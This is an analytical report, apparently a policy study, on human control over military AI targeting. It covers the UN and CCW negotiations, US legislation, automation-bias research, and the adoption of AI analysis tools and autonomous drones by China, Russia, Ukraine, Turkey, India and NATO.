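| Political declaration on military AI (November 2023) | "Appropriate care" and a responsible human chain of command | 58 states by late 2024, but not China, Russia or India |
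| UN expert group's draft (December 2025) | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Provisional consensus, before diplomats weakened it |
| Military AI summit in Spain (February 2026) | Human responsibility for AI-powered weapons | 35 of the 85 states attending, but not the United States or China |
| UN committee resolution (October 2026) | Nothing directly, since it calls for negotiations | 163 states |

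The United States wrote the political declaration and launched it in February 2023. That version included the directive's phrase about human judgment and a pledge to keep people in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. The November 2023 version, which other states endorsed, omits both, but it covers all military AI, including software that only recommends targets. The directive does not cover such software.

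Fewer states are endorsing the documents produced at the summits on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. About 60 states, including the United States, endorsed the document from the 2024 summit in Seoul. Only 35 signed the one from the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, including Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine. Reuters reported that delegates partly blamed strained relations between the United States and Europe, so the drop may reflect politics more than changed views on human control.

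The United States has also changed its votes at the UN, supporting resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024 but opposing one in 2025. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 156 supporters of the 2025 resolution. The United States voted no again on October 29, 2026, along with Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The switch came before the operations in Venezuela and Iran, so those operations cannot have caused it. A new administration that distrusts international rules is a likelier explanation.

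### The Senate's attempt to define judgment

Congress may make the directive's phrase more specific. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a framework in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defense bill, which the committee finished on June 10, 2026. The military would have to build systems that operators can supervise, interrupt and switch to manual control. It would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and keep a database of failures and near misses. The bill would ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

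Most of the wording came from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The records of a system's logic could help investigators work out why it picked a target, but they would not show how carefully anyone checked the choice. The committee also told the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and assigned realistic testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds.

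The House has its own version of the defense bill, H.R. 8800, and the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* tracks amendments to it. The Senate committee's provisions were still not law in early December.

### Two more years of talks in Geneva

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which governments can add protocols on particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They last agreed on a new protocol in 2003.

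By December 2025 the convention's expert group had a fairly detailed draft. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep autonomous weapons within the law. Under the draft, states should limit the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out on its own. They should also be able to deactivate the weapon, and should prevent it from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention.

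The draft covers any system that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention, even if a person set the target's parameters in advance. It therefore covers the drones that hit launchers while the commander sleeps, but not Maven or Lavender, because they pass their suggestions to a person. So the most detailed international text on human control leaves out the way democracies are known to have used AI for targeting.

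IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), relaying a Washington Post investigation, reported that the United States and Russia had forced several safeguards out of the draft in September 2026, including a requirement for people to review targets that AI selects. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds from the Post's account that the two countries also removed requirements for weapons to work predictably and reliably and for users to consider ethics. Each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, nearly twice as many people as most other delegations had, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits. Some of the provisions that American diplomats refused to accept internationally resemble rules that the Pentagon's own directive already sets for US forces.

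*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported on the last day of the session that diplomats were unsure whether they would reach any agreement. The group did adopt its report by consensus, according to a UN transcript, but the agreed wording on human control did not commit every country to the same thing. Turkey stated for the record, according to another UN transcript, that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards and do not require "constant direct human control".

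By then 76 states supported moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). At the convention's review conference, which opened in Geneva on November 16, a clear majority first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the text at about 2 a.m. on the final night would have had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and by 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold writes for a publication of Lex International, which funds work in favor of a treaty, but Reuters reported the same basic outcome.

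The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework (Jurist). The United States favored voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. Still, the new mandate goes a little further than the last one, which was only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (UN, 2025). A diplomat from a country that wants new laws called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse" (Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots'*, 2026).

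During the conference, the campaigners' count of supporters rose to 98. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* is worded slightly more strongly than Jurist's description of the same states as "supporting or open to" negotiating one. The 163 votes at the UN in October were for negotiations on "an instrument", so a government could vote in favour while hoping for a voluntary text. A single count can be misleading. India, for example, did not vote against the October resolution, but Lex International named it as a key opponent of negotiations in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*.

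### Whether practice sets the norm

These negotiations may matter less than they seem to. Scholars such as Finnemore and Sikkink had mostly studied norms that campaigners and diplomats promote in public. In a 2018 article, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Changing Norms in International Relations*, Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, political scientists at the University of Southern Denmark, argued that militaries also shape what people consider appropriate through the routine work of designing, testing and using weapons.

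On their account, a military first automates part of a task because people are too slow or too few. Operators then do less, and the military changes their training and screens to fit the smaller role. After some years that role looks normal, and engineers design the next system around it. This can happen without anyone arguing in public that people should do less, and a standard already exists in practice by the time diplomats try to write one.

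In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its crew of two. The system had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later found that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. A person was in the loop but had little chance of catching the mistake.

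Some official texts seem to follow existing practice. The Pentagon's exemption for supervised defensive systems, for example, covers weapons that navies had used for decades before officials wrote the exemption. The UN draft of December 2025 likewise allows for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems".

The history of land mines counts against a strong version of the theory, in which practice alone sets the norm. Governments that joined the 1997 ban destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, which they would hardly have done if their commitments had no effect. But the ban was weakest among the countries facing the greatest threat. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all close to Russia, announced that they were leaving the treaty.

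Widespread behavior can also continue while most people think it is wrong. The Israeli military insisted that analysts must examine every target independently, and did not defend the 20-second reviews reported for Lavender. It would have had less reason to insist on independent examination if it had felt free to treat a glance as adequate review. The reported practice may have changed what officers considered normal, but their government was still not willing to defend it.

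### How well people check a machine's suggestions

Very little is known about how long officers spend on each target in war, and most of the available figures come from interviews. In 2024 an American targeting officer told Bloomberg that an operator could approve as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. These are the officer's estimates, and the software might have saved time on clerical steps without reducing the time spent on judgment.

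Israel had enough staff to spend longer than the reported 20 seconds checking each person Lavender marked. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 people reportedly marked in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the checks would take about 6,200 hours, or about five weeks for 30 analysts, which a large military could have staffed. Even ten minutes may be too short to establish whether someone is a militant. If the system's reported 10% error rate applied to the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

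How often people accept a machine's suggestions is a poor measure of how well they check them unless the machine's accuracy is also known. If software is right 95 percent of the time, a perfect reviewer accepts 95 percent of its suggestions, only slightly fewer than someone who approves everything and catches no errors. Airports test screeners by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray pictures and counting how many the screeners notice. A military could do the same with false targets in training.

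Laboratory experiments measure this more directly. In a 1999 study by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students flew a simulated aircraft and watched their gauges for events. Students who had only the gauges caught 97 percent of the events. Others had the same gauges and a computer aid that usually warned them of events. When the aid failed to warn them, they caught only 59 percent.

A 2024 study by Colin Holbrook and colleagues comes closer to targeting. Participants saw a quick series of images, marked some as enemies and others as civilians, and then decided whether to fire a missile. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and the researchers had told them it could be wrong. When it disagreed, people changed their minds about two-thirds of the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent.

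Training seems to help. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested whether 9,000 adults in nine countries would accept advice from a person or an AI about whether an aircraft was hostile. People who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much, while those who knew the most were more careful. But none of the participants in the three studies were soldiers in combat. Officers with real responsibility might be more careful, or less careful after twelve hours on shift.

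More human control does not always prevent mistakes either. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computers correctly showed the plane climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. A better standard would therefore cover whether a person has the time, information and training to notice an error, as well as whether a person gives the order.

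The evidence supports a modest version of Bode and Huelss's theory. The American and Israeli militaries both have rules that call for human judgment, and officers in both have said that people approved targets in under a minute. These accounts are too few to establish how common this was. There is also no comparable figure from a military with a stricter rule, so nobody can yet tell whether better wording would have made people look longer at targets.

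### What the record predicts

The predictions below are based on the history of drones and cyber operations. They cover what governments will do about human control through the end of 2028, when the Geneva mandate ends. The percentages are rough judgments from a handful of cases.

All 193 UN members accepted the cyber norm on critical infrastructure, which left each government to judge what the law allowed. Governments that disagree about human control will probably also settle on words like "appropriate" that each can apply as it likes.

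The rules a state had accepted seldom predicted how it acted under threat. Russia attacked Ukraine's power grid six months after Russia's own expert had joined the consensus against such attacks, and the Netherlands armed its drones after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. States at war or close to it will therefore probably be the first to remove people from decisions about individual targets. Horowitz's theory also implies that software that recommends targets will spread faster than autonomous weapons.

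Governments have usually denied carrying out cyberattacks, and few outside the American alliance adopted the US legal argument for drone strikes. Most governments will probably answer criticism of AI targeting by insisting that a person made the decision. American allies may borrow American wording, as Canada and Australia did over Syria.

Most of the states that object to binding rules will probably be those that already have advanced weapons or want to sell them. Campaigners may move the talks to another forum, as they did with land mines, and some observers have already suggested this. A majority could then agree on a treaty without the consent of Russia or the United States, but the treaty would not bind either country.

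Armed drones spread fastest once China and Turkey were selling them, so the next jump in adoption of autonomous weapons will probably follow the arrival of a new exporter or a war near the countries adopting them.

| Prediction to the end of 2028 | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Any text that both the United States and Russia accept will leave the level of human control to each government | 90% | Both accept a minimum standard of review, inspections or a ban on weapons that target people |
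| States at war or near one will be the first to use weapons that pick out people or vehicles, whatever they have signed | 80% | Most new users are far from any war, or a state at war gives up such weapons because of a promise |
| More militaries will start using AI to recommend targets than will start using autonomous weapons | 85% | New users of autonomous weapons outnumber new users of targeting software |
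| Most governments accused of weak control will claim that a person decided, and few outside the American alliance will cite American practice | 75% | Several such governments defend autonomous attacks on people by pointing to the United States |
| The United States, Russia and Israel will stay out of any binding treaty | 90% | One of them joins a treaty that limits these weapons |
| Purchases of autonomous weapons will jump after a new exporter appears or a war breaks out nearby | 70% | Purchases jump soon after an American operation among states with no new seller and no new threat |

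Critics of democratic military AI would have the strongest evidence for their claim if the predictions about American practice and timing failed. The other four predictions, if they came true, would be weaker evidence about that claim, because states could ignore their promises whether or not they were copying the United States.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Outsiders can count drones fairly well, but they cannot see how much control people have over a strike, because it looks the same from the ground whether an officer studied the target for an hour or not at all. This will make several of the predictions hard to score, especially the one about which states first let weapons choose people or vehicles to attack. A government can also remove people from targeting decisions and keep claiming that they are involved, and a rival that assumes this has happened may remove people from its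 own decisions.

Secrecy also makes copying harder to detect. Other countries' officers could conclude from American or Israeli practice that a brief human check is enough, and their governments might never mention it. Evidence of this influence would have to come from training manuals, software specifications and interviews with operators.

Software also spreads more easily than aircraft. Baykar may not have been able to build drones fast enough for its customers, but a company can copy a program almost for free. An army that already owns thousands of drones with cameras and processors could update them to choose targets. The nine-year wait after the first American drone strikes may therefore be a poor guide, which is one reason confidence in the prediction about timing is only 70 percent. But the army must still train the software on the vehicles and terrain it will meet, and persuade commanders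 to trust it. Cyber commands had similar trouble turning available tools into working operations.

Speed may be the most important difference. A Reaper can circle for hours, so its pilot usually loses little by taking an extra minute to decide, but a crew facing a hundred incoming drones may not survive the same delay. If both sides automate, each has a reason to remove another human step, which could produce the arms race that Craig did not find among cyber forces.

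But the need for speed varies widely. An air-defense crew must decide before incoming missiles hit, and jamming can prevent a drone pilot from making a decision at all. No comparable threat forces an officer to approve a strike on a building or suspected militant from a long list in 20 seconds. That pace depends on how many targets commanders want to hit each day and how many reviewers they assign. Democracies could slow it down without losing to a faster enemy system, although they might hit fewer targets.

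## What other militaries have done since

The American operations in Venezuela and Iran began in January and February 2026. Anything another country started before 2026 cannot be a response to them, though it could be a response to Project Maven, Israel's targeting software or the war in Ukraine. The table separates analysis software, including language models, from autonomy in weapons because a country can have a lot of one and little of the other.

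| | Analysis software before 2026 | Autonomy in weapons before 2026 | New or larger in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | ChatBIT, built on Meta's Llama (2024); requests for the Chinese models GLM (2024) and DeepSeek (2025) | Research on drones that can find targets without a radio link (2024); uncrewed combat aircraft on parade (2025) | Request for servers to run two Chinese models in a command system (January) |
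| Russia | Suspected military hackers use Qwen, a Chinese model (2025) | V2U attack drone (2025) | Planned growth of a drone branch formed in November 2025 |
| Ukraine | Palantir software combines satellite images with intelligence (2022) | About 10,000 drones with AI guidance (2024); 33,000 guidance kits on order (2025) | Battlefield data opened to companies that train AI for drones (January) |
| Turkey | A defense company's own language model (by 2024) | Kargu-2 attack drone (by 2020); uncrewed jet Kızılelma first flies (2022) | Planned first deliveries of Kızılelma |
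| India | Military AI council (2019); 75 AI products on show (2022) | Israeli-designed loitering munitions used against Pakistan (2025) | Army's "year of networking and data centricity" (announced in January) |
| US allies | NATO buys Maven (March 2025); Britain and France sign with AI companies (late 2025) | Germany pays for AI-guided drones for Ukraine (2024) | German order for attack drones (February) |

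All the dated entries in the last column predate the Iran war, so none can be a response to it. Governments may have reacted since in ways that are not yet public, because an army often needs a year or more to buy equipment based on what it has learned.

### Chinese requests and contracts

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) analyzed 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020, in a sample of more than 66,000 purchasing records from units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and state-owned defense companies. These records contradict Verdi and Khlaaf's statement to Euronews in March 2026 that no public information showed China integrating AI into its military.

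In *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of requests the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 for AI to help with command, surveillance and targeting. Its requests for language models came after good Chinese ones were released. In October 2024 the PLA wanted to run Zhipu's GLM language model on an office network, according to a US congressional report described in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

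In August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a system that uses DeepSeek to translate, answer questions, write documents and analyze flight paths, which is ordinary office and intelligence work. McFaul and Bresnick describe this request in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, along with another for DeepSeek to help command an "unmanned cluster", or group of uncrewed vehicles. That use is closer to weapons, but a program that coordinates drones doesn't necessarily choose what they attack.

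Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, identified companies that had won contracts, most of them private. This is better evidence than a purchase request, which shows only that a unit wanted something. They found dozens of documents in six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek. That is few for a purchasing site that posts about 25,000 notices a day, although most of them have nothing to do with AI. Reuters, whose account appeared in Taipei Times (2025), could not verify all the tenders. McFaul and Bresnick were arguing for tighter limits on chip sales to China, so they had a reason to emphasize Chinese progress, but they acknowledge that they cannot tell from their documents how widely the PLA has adopted military AI.

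These records are more consistent with a narrower version of Verdi and Khlaaf's claim, because none of them shows China using a language model in an actual attack. But the PLA has not fought a major war in nearly five decades, so it would have had almost no chance to do so even if every headquarters had the software.

Chinese research on AI weapons also predates the American operations. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, includes a 2024 paper from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, whose researchers shrank an image-processing model so that it could run on a drone and support targeting even when communications were cut. In a study published in early 2026, the Academy of Military Sciences ran target-recognition software in simulated naval operations with drones, ships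 and uncrewed submarines. According to The Decoder, the PLA is also testing AI for uncrewed combat vehicles. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of these systems would attack without a person's approval, so they cannot tell how close China is to adopting autonomous weapons.

Chinese military AI began before the 2026 operations, so they can't have prompted it, but the timing allows for Project Maven having done so. The Pentagon set up Maven in April 2017, and China published its national AI plan that July, according to Mishra and colleagues. Three months is a short time to write a plan covering the whole economy, so Chinese officials were probably already working on it when Maven began. Maven could still have influenced the later contracts for targeting software.

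### Chinese reactions to American use

China's first official response was critical. Asked on March 11, 2026, about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of American models, defense ministry spokesman Jiang Bin said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026). He also warned against "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" and mentioned *The Terminator*, according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*.

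Liu reports in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* that six weeks later PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, praised the American campaign as the first to use AI throughout the cycle of operations, from analyzing intelligence to assessing strike results. The newspaper said this had "practically demonstrated and validated" the technology's military value, and urged the PLA to adopt it faster.

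The PLA Daily commentary meets the test of stated reasons because an official outlet cited an American campaign as a reason to speed up, but it doesn't show that anyone changed a plan. Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026), an opinion article reviewing Chinese military writing, argues that the war mostly reinforced what Chinese military researchers already believed. Before the war, researchers at the PLA's Rocket Force University of Engineering had described systems that would combine drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals to plan attacks. Researchers who had wanted such systems for years could now cite the war when they asked for funding.

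Some Chinese analysts pointed to American advantages that would be hard to copy quickly. Kuang Lasheng of the Academy of Military Sciences argued that American AI worked well in Iran because it had years of human intelligence and technical collection behind it. Acquiring software like Maven would not give a country any of that. Chinese analysts also thought the war had exposed weaknesses in American forces and alliances, according to *150 Days of Iran War* (Yang, 2026).

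The PLA has learned from American wars before. Kumar (2026), in *Chinese Lessons from the US-Israel-Iran War in 2026*, writes that the Gulf War of 1991 showed Chinese leaders how obsolete their weapons were, and that the Iraq War pushed them toward the command reforms of 2015 and 2016. Those reforms came more than ten years after the invasion of Iraq, so if the Iran war has a similar effect, purchasing records from 2026 would hardly show it. The House committees' records don't settle whether the war has had an effect either. IANS dates three more requests for Chinese models, one to May and two to July, but doesn't give the year, so it is unclear whether requests increased after the war.

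If the American example is influencing China, it is mainly by showing that the technology works and by alarming China as a rival. Jiang treated American use as misconduct rather than as permission to do the same. *Drawing the Line*, a June 2026 essay from Fudan University in China, also criticized American practice, arguing that human judgment matters only if operators have enough information, enough time and real power to refuse.

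The PLA's public position on human control has not weakened. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched PLA Daily for articles that gave a human commander the final authority over AI. He found 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025, a 3.4-fold increase, while articles about AI generally grew 2.6-fold. His keyword counts measure what the newspaper printed, not what officers believe. But in April 2026 PLA Daily also published an article by a researcher who said the Iran war had sped up a shift away from "human-led linear killing".

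Lim also suggests a domestic reason for China to rely more on AI. By January 2026 Xi Jinping had removed five of the six people he had appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022, including its most experienced commanders. In Lim's view, Xi distrusts his generals and hopes that machines can make up for some of what the military has lost. Xi would have that motive even if the United States had never used Claude.

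### Models that anyone can download

China's military can use a capable model without an American contractor's permission. Developers of *open-weight* models publish the numbers learned in training, so anyone can download and run a copy. A military can install one on an isolated network, adjust it with its own data and keep using it even if the developer objects.

In 2024, six Chinese researchers, some from the Academy of Military Sciences, adapted Llama 2, a model from the American company Meta, into ChatBIT, a program for gathering intelligence and answering military questions. They trained it on only 100,000 military dialogues and did not say whether it had entered service. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reports that Meta's terms prohibited military use, but that the company had little means of enforcing them. The researchers' paper appeared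 in June, five months before Meta opened Llama to American national security agencies, so they could not have been following American military use of Llama.

Since then, good Chinese models have made Llama less important. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. A military that cannot license Claude or GPT can therefore download a model that scores about as well on general tests as the best closed models did a few months earlier.

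The gap in military use may be much larger. ChatBIT's researchers used the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a small model even then. According to Cheung and Lau, PLA experts judged DeepSeek's R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles in the field. The experts found the smaller V3 more practical, but it reasoned less deeply and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Classified networks also need approved hardware and trained staff, whatever model they run.

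Chinese researchers have also used *distillation* to learn from closed American models. They send a strong model many questions, save its answers and train a smaller model to produce similar ones. The Reuters review describes a PLA intelligence and cyber unit that wanted help with sensitive source code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified work. The unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarize software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that would run inside military networks. Anthropic warned that distilled models may lack the originals' safety features.

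So American companies have supplied part of China's military AI, mostly against their own rules, but through products and published models that civilians could also use. GPT-3.5 would still have been able to summarize that code if the Pentagon had never bought Claude.

Russian hackers seem to have used the Chinese models too. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported spying software that used Alibaba's Qwen to generate its commands. The team linked the software, with moderate confidence, to a group that Western governments identify as part of Russian military intelligence. The hackers reached Qwen through a public website, so they didn't need an American example or a sale by the Chinese government.

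### Jamming in Ukraine

The fastest adoption of autonomy in weapons has had little to do with language models. Both armies in Ukraine depend on small attack drones, and radio jamming defeats many of them. Even without jamming, a drone often loses its signal as it drops behind trees or a hill on its final approach.

Autonomous terminal guidance helps steer a drone over the last few hundred meters to its target. The pilot flies toward a vehicle and marks it on the video screen. A small computer on the drone finds the same shape in each new frame and steers to keep it in the center. If the radio link fails, the drone continues toward the target. The software can lose a vehicle that drives behind a house, or follow something similar instead, and the pilot may no longer be able to correct it. Such a drone still counts as semi-autonomous under American definitions.

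In a March 2025 report for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar estimated that this kind of guidance raised the success rate of drone attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The figures are rough, but even a smaller improvement would pay for itself. If a drone costs $500 and guidance adds $200, each hit costs about $3,300 in drones without guidance, at a 15 percent success rate, and about $930 with it, at 75 percent. An army facing heavy jamming would want this equipment regardless of what the United States did.

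According to the best available figures, AI-guided drones were still a small part of Ukraine's arsenal. Ukraine bought about 10,000 of them in 2024, when it made nearly two million drones of all kinds, so about one in 200 had AI guidance. In July 2025 the American-German company Auterion announced that the Pentagon would pay for 33,000 guidance kits for Ukraine. Those kits would equip less than 1 percent of the 4.5 million drones that Ukraine planned to buy that year, though other companies were also selling guidance modules.

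The Pentagon's order is evidence that a democracy directly sped up another country's adoption, but it did so through money and equipment, and Ukraine already wanted the technology. American companies had also supplied analysis software from early in the war. Mishra and colleagues describe how Ukraine used Palantir's MetaConstellation to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence, including during the liberation of Kherson in 2022. In January 2026, Ukraine and Palantir opened a collection of battlefield data that companies can use to train AI to intercept drones. Ukraine now has experience that American companies want, so each side is learning from the other.

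Russia's program is harder to attribute to American influence. Russian troops were using the V2U drone about a year before the American operations of 2026, and they faced the same jamming as the Ukrainians. Ukrainian military intelligence examined the V2U in 2025 and reported that it could search for and choose targets by itself. Inside was an American-designed Nvidia processor on a Chinese-made board. These are civilian parts, so their availability looks more like a common cause of adoption in different countries than something an early adopter provided.

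A country far behind in frontier models can still build a drone that recognizes vehicles, because recognizing vehicles takes a much smaller program. Verdi told Euronews that Russia, Iran and North Korea were even less likely than China to have autonomous weapons because their AI was less sophisticated, but the V2U is evidence against that inference.

Armies can counter jamming without adopting autonomy, however. In 2024 Russia began using many drones that trail a thin fiber-optic cable, and Ukraine soon did the same. The cable carries video and commands that a jammer cannot block, so the pilot stays in control until impact. But the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break. Each drone also needs a pilot, so an army short of pilots still has a reason to automate.

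### Turkey, India and an older Israeli export

Turkey may have used a weapon of this kind before Russia did. In 2021 a UN panel on Libya reported that forces allied with Turkey had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, against retreating troops in 2020. It described the drones as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator must choose the target, and the panel did not establish that the drones had selected anyone on their own. Either way, Turkey had the drone on the battlefield before frontier models could help a targeting officer.

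Turkey's larger projects also began before 2026. Kızılelma, an uncrewed jet built by Baykar, first flew in December 2022, and in November 2025 it shot down a target drone with an air-to-air missile. Public accounts do not make clear how much of that attack its software handled without a person. Havelsan, another Turkish defense company, had its own language model by then. Turkey's fight against insurgents and its difficulty in buying foreign weapons explain these programs better than anything the United States did in 2026.

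India set up a council on military AI in 2019 and displayed 75 AI products for its armed forces in July 2022. Two years later it published principles for trustworthy military AI, which Mishra and colleagues compare with American and British ones. The wording may have spread from one government to another, but India also had disputes with China and Pakistan to prepare for. In January 2026 its army declared a year of "networking and data centricity". The declaration came eight months after India's short war with Pakistan, in which both sides used drones heavily, and before any report that American forces had used Claude.

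Israel, a democracy, sold China, Turkey and India an early autonomous weapon called the Harpy, a loitering munition that searches an area for radar signals and dives at the source without an operator choosing it. China bought Harpies in the 1990s. The Harpy fits the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, though it targets radars rather than people. These sales are stronger evidence than anything involving frontier models that democracies spread autonomous weapons by supplying them. They suggest that governments worried about this spread should look at what democracies sell as well as what they do in war.

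### NATO's purchase of Maven

American allies have copied American practice most closely. In March 2025 NATO signed a contract with Palantir for a version of the Maven Smart System for its military headquarters. The purchase took about six months, which is very fast for NATO. According to the announcement, the system would use language models as well as other kinds of AI. Britain announced a partnership with Palantir that September, with military contracts that could be worth up to £750 million over five years.

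NATO's purchase meets the tests of supply and exposure better than any other case here. Its officers had worked beside Americans who used Maven, and NATO bought the system from the same company. It also had a reason to choose the same system as the Americans, because allied headquarters need to exchange information with American ones. Russia's invasion of Ukraine made NATO want faster targeting but did not require it to choose Maven. The American example probably affected which system the alliance bought, and perhaps how soon. CSET's *Coalition Operations* finds that the main obstacles to sharing such systems among allies are political or bureaucratic.

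In December 2025, France's defense ministry signed an agreement with Mistral, a French AI company, whose models it plans to run on French-controlled infrastructure. The ministry signed before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon became public, so the dispute cannot have caused its choice of a domestic supplier. But US allies may now see more reason to avoid depending on American suppliers, after Washington cut one off within days.

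None of these contracts is for an autonomous weapon. Germany has moved closer to autonomous weapons. In 2024 it paid the German company Helsing to supply Ukraine with thousands of AI-guided drones. In February 2026, three days before the Iran campaign began, a parliamentary committee approved buying attack drones from Helsing and another company, Stark, for the German army, starting with the brigade it is stationing in Lithuania. German officials cited the threat from Russia to justify the purchase, and the drones had been developed using lessons from Ukraine.

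## Signals that slow or speed copying

Foreign governments learned about the use of AI in the Iran campaign partly because American officials publicized it. Within two months, the Chinese military's newspaper cited the campaign as a reason to adopt such tools faster.

Early adopters also send signals when they sell a weapon, defend its use as legal or promise to hold back. A signal changes another state's conduct if it causes that state to buy, build or give up something, or to do so sooner than it would have. Few signals have clearly had this effect.

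### Sales, successes and legal arguments

The arrival of a new seller has the best record as a sign that copying will speed up. Armed drones spread much faster once China, and later Turkey, began exporting them. This signal also gave some warning in Turkey's case, as Qatar ordered Turkish TB2s in 2018, about three years before the number of operators jumped. The equivalent for autonomous weapons would be a new seller offering a cheap drone that chooses its own targets, with few conditions on its use.

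Publicized success in battle probably speeds copying too, but mostly when other governments can buy the weapons they have seen used. Azerbaijan's victory in 2020 drew far more drone buyers than years of American strikes had, and by then Turkey had a drone for sale.

A military can also choose how much to publicize its use of AI. Central Command could have fought the same campaign without mentioning AI. That might have made the example a little less striking abroad, but Congress and American voters would have known even less about how the military chooses targets, and reporters would probably have revealed much of the AI use anyway.

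Open legal defense has a weaker record. Some allies borrowed American wording about Syria, but few governments outside the alliance took up the argument.

The effect of talk of a race is harder to judge because such talk usually accompanies real weapons programs. The best historical case is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians and some intelligence officials warned that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful. The United States went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway, though it had other reasons to want them. Military AI is even harder to count than missiles, so a false alarm could last longer. However, Craig found no clear sign that countries founded cyber units because their rivals had them.

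### How a rival's weapons affect public opinion

Talk of a race could also make voters in a democracy more willing to accept autonomous weapons. In August 2018, Brookings, a Washington think tank, asked 2,000 American internet users whether AI should be developed for warfare. Thirty percent said yes and 39 percent said no. When asked to assume that adversaries were already developing it, 45 percent said yes and 25 percent said no. The share who were unsure hardly changed.

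The same respondents appear to have answered both questions, one after the other, and the second question suggests a reason to change their answer. "AI for warfare" also includes many uses besides autonomous weapons.

In survey experiments on autonomous weapons, Horowitz gave groups different descriptions of the weapons so that differences in support would reflect the descriptions. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a student newspaper's account of a lecture he gave, reports that support rose when people heard that other nations were developing the weapons. He said that once people heard adversaries already had the technology, their moral qualms "go away". That overstates what an average can show, since some people presumably kept their qualms.

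In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), the political scientist Charli Carpenter objected that leading questions can almost always sway people. Her earlier survey had found widespread opposition to autonomous weapons. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that he was measuring how political arguments change opinion, not what the public's conscience is. He also admitted that his sample did not represent the whole population and that he had not tested a description in which autonomous weapons were worse than other weapons.

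Carpenter's objection matters a lot for whether autonomous weapons offend the public conscience, which some lawyers think would make them illegal. It matters less for whether news of a rival's program wins support for these weapons at home. Governments do use such news as a leading argument, and Horowitz's experiments imitate that.

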